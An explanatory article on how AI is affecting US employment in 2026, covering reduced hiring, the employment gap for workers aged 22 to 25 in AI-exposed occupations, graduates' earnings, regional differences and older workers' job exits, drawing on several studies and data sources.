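American employers are laying off few people and hiring few. In September 2026 they hired 5.4 million people, or 3.4 percent of employment, and laid off 1.6 million, or 1 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Unemployment was 4.0 percent that month, but the average spell of unemployment had reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021 (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

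Another possible reason for low hiring is a shortage of workers. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes an economist who thinks employers can't add many jobs because most people who want work already have it. Employers still had 7.7 million vacancies in October. But a severe shortage would normally push up pay, and hourly pay rose only 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

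Announced layoffs suggest that AI has had a small effect so far. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of the layoffs employers made in September 2026. The count leaves out teams that shrink because employers don't replace people who leave. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI since, as Brookings points out, a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit they hired too many people. The monthly number is also volatile, with companies blaming AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

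Reduced hiring may account for a much larger number of missing jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the workforce, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. In a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), they write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

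The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Their estimate also depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have followed its 2005–2019 trend. But if AI caused even a fifth of the gap, it would have eliminated 300,000 jobs this way, more than all the layoffs companies have attributed to it.

Layoffs could still come later. Goldman expects the current pattern to last about another year before AI displaces more people. In earlier decades, the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator fell mostly during recessions and did not recover afterwards. If AI job losses also came mostly during recessions, layoffs would peak when the fewest employers were hiring.

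### Young workers in exposed occupations

Young people depend most on new hiring because few of them already have a career job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks their employment using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

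They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with what it would have been if it had kept pace,

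shortfall in exposed occupations = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. A wave of layoffs would have pushed up the share of young workers leaving their employer in highly exposed occupations. Instead, that share has dropped since 2022, and by no less than it did where exposure is lowest. Base pay changed little with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

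Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge gained through practice. They regard this as suggestive only.

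The 19 percent figure compares young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it can include people who found work elsewhere. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten graduates who would have become programmers become nursing assistants instead. The totals are now 90 and 110, so employment is 18 percent lower in the exposed group, although everyone has a job. In the ADP data, the decline in exposed occupations alone would have reduced total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent, but growth in other occupations made up for about two-thirds of that. Choosing a different occupation may therefore have protected many young people. Total employment in their age group still fell by 1.9 percent, while it grew in every older age group.

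### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, part of which began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic. By mid-2020 it had gained 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 or so are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the gain was gone.

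Education could also account for part of the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted many graduates' schooling. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is closer to AI's effect if graduates are less well prepared than before, but if AI is replacing what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

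The decline also looks smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health care and government. The evidence is therefore strongest for office industries, and some young people may have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

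Other researchers find little or no effect. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant difference between more and less exposed occupations in how job postings and layoffs changed as AI spread. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out displacement on a very large scale. The average American worker in their survey saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years, well above any job loss measured so far.

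This is compatible with the ADP results. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so employers could cut back sharply on hiring them without much effect on total postings. Entry-level postings do seem to have become scarcer in industries that use AI widely. Their share of all postings in those industries was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, according to the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US.

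The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be causing the weak job market for young graduates. It notes that fewer of them now work in jobs that don't require a degree than did after the Great Recession. Brookings calls the research as a whole inconclusive. It cites work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

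AI is probably one of several causes of the hiring slump. The cause makes little difference to someone looking for a first job today. It matters more for how long the slump will last, because employers may hire again when interest rates fall, but not if AI has taken over the work.

### Moving and choosing an occupation when openings are scarce

A hiring slump among young people weakens migration because they are the most likely to move, and places that lose jobs shrink mainly because fewer young people arrive. The slump can reduce the gain from moving even if it hits every place equally. Suppose a graduate has a 60 percent chance of an office job at home and an 80 percent chance in a large city, and without one would take a job that pays $20,000 a year less. Moving raises expected pay by $4,000 a year, so a $12,000 move pays for itself in three years. If hiring falls by a quarter everywhere,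 the chances become 45 and 60 percent. The gain from moving then drops to $3,000 a year, and recovering the $12,000 takes four years.

The actual decline has varied by region. The table shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed between November 2022 and June 2026, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

| Region | Change in employment |
|---|---|
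| West | −21% |
| Northeast | −13% |
| Midwest | −9% |
| South | −7% |

These differences are much larger than maps of AI exposure would suggest. Moving could still help somewhat, since the decline in the South was only a third as large as in the West, but no region gained jobs of this kind for young people. The figures also partly reflect where young people chose to live. If graduates who would once have gone to Seattle took similar jobs in Atlanta, employment would fall in the West and rise in the South, and the table would already include some of the benefit of moving.

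Reduced hiring could also slow the recovery of places that lose jobs. After the China shock, the largest group of new workers in exposed places was people who had been too young to work when it began. Many of the new jobs were in health care and restaurants, so a slump in office hiring might send more young people into those industries. But employers there would have to keep hiring, and they may not be able to take everyone. In November 2026, health care added 17,000 jobs, compared with a monthly average of 30,000 over the past year, and leisure and hospitality lost 31,000.

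Young people lose less by changing occupation than a claims processor with 15 years of experience does, because they have less skill to give up. Their main problem is timing. A student who chose computer science in 2022, before ChatGPT, would typically have graduated in 2026. Goldman Sachs thinks students are already changing majors in response to AI, perhaps faster than in past adjustments, which took a few years (Fortune, 2026). But the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign that students are avoiding exposed degrees or that young graduates are working outside their field. It suggests students may not know which degrees to avoid, or may expect the courses and jobs to change.

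Moving or changing majors doesn't help much if there are too few openings overall. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Unlike unemployment insurance, this would also reach people who have never had a job.

### The cost of a bad start

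People who start work when jobs are scarce earn less for years. Among Americans who graduated from college between 1974 and 2011, a large recession at graduation lowered earnings by about 10 percent in the first year. Some graduates couldn't find full-time work, and hourly pay was about 4 percent lower. Most of the effects faded within seven years. If a 10 percent loss shrank evenly to zero over that time, it would add up to about 40 percent of one year's pay, or $20,000 for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. Established workers typically lose much more after a mass layoff.

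Graduates in the fields most exposed to AI may be having a similar experience now, even without a recession. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each major's exposure by the occupations its graduates usually entered before AI spread. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop therefore still counts as exposed, which avoids the problem of the ten would-be programmers in the earlier example. In the version published by the Census Bureau, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries.

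*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) singles out computer science and related fields. This is unusual, because graduates from high-paying majors normally lose the least in a recession. The finding strengthens the case that AI is involved, but *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) notes that technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. However, an analysis of millions of university syllabi found that graduates who had studied more of the material that AI can handle got their first jobs faster, and at higher pay, after ChatGPT's release.

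These losses also may not fade within seven years. Graduates who start in a recession can move to better jobs once employers hire again. But if AI permanently reduces the number of junior office jobs, today's graduates may never get the experience that senior jobs require. Employers could then run short of experienced staff a decade from now, which might lead them to train beginners again.

### Older workers in exposed jobs

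AI could also end careers early, either because employers lay off older workers or because those workers would rather retire than learn new tools. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher 2026) uses a government survey to measure whether employed people aged 55 or over were still working a year later. Before ChatGPT, those in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to have stopped working, even after adjusting for education, pay and other differences. Since then, most of that advantage has disappeared.

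For computer programmers, the estimated chance of stopping work within a year rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent, and for accountants from 9.9 to 12.1 percent. For painters, who have little exposure to AI, it hardly changed, from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. A significant part of the overall increase was in unemployment, while the share who said they had retired barely rose. This is evidence that some older workers want to keep working and can't find a job, but there is little evidence here that AI is driving people into early retirement. Sanzenbacher warns that other changes, such as cuts to government research funding, may have hit exposed jobs at the same time.

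This result and the ADP data, in which fewer people of every age are leaving their employers, can both be true. Most people who leave an employer go to another one, but Sanzenbacher counts only those who stop working. If fewer workers change employers, total departures can fall even as more of the people who leave end up without a job.

The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* finds that older workers are on average better placed than younger ones to benefit from AI, but less able to adjust when it disrupts their work. A 60-year-old programmer has few working years left to earn back the cost of a move or a training course, and could spend the first of those years looking for a job.
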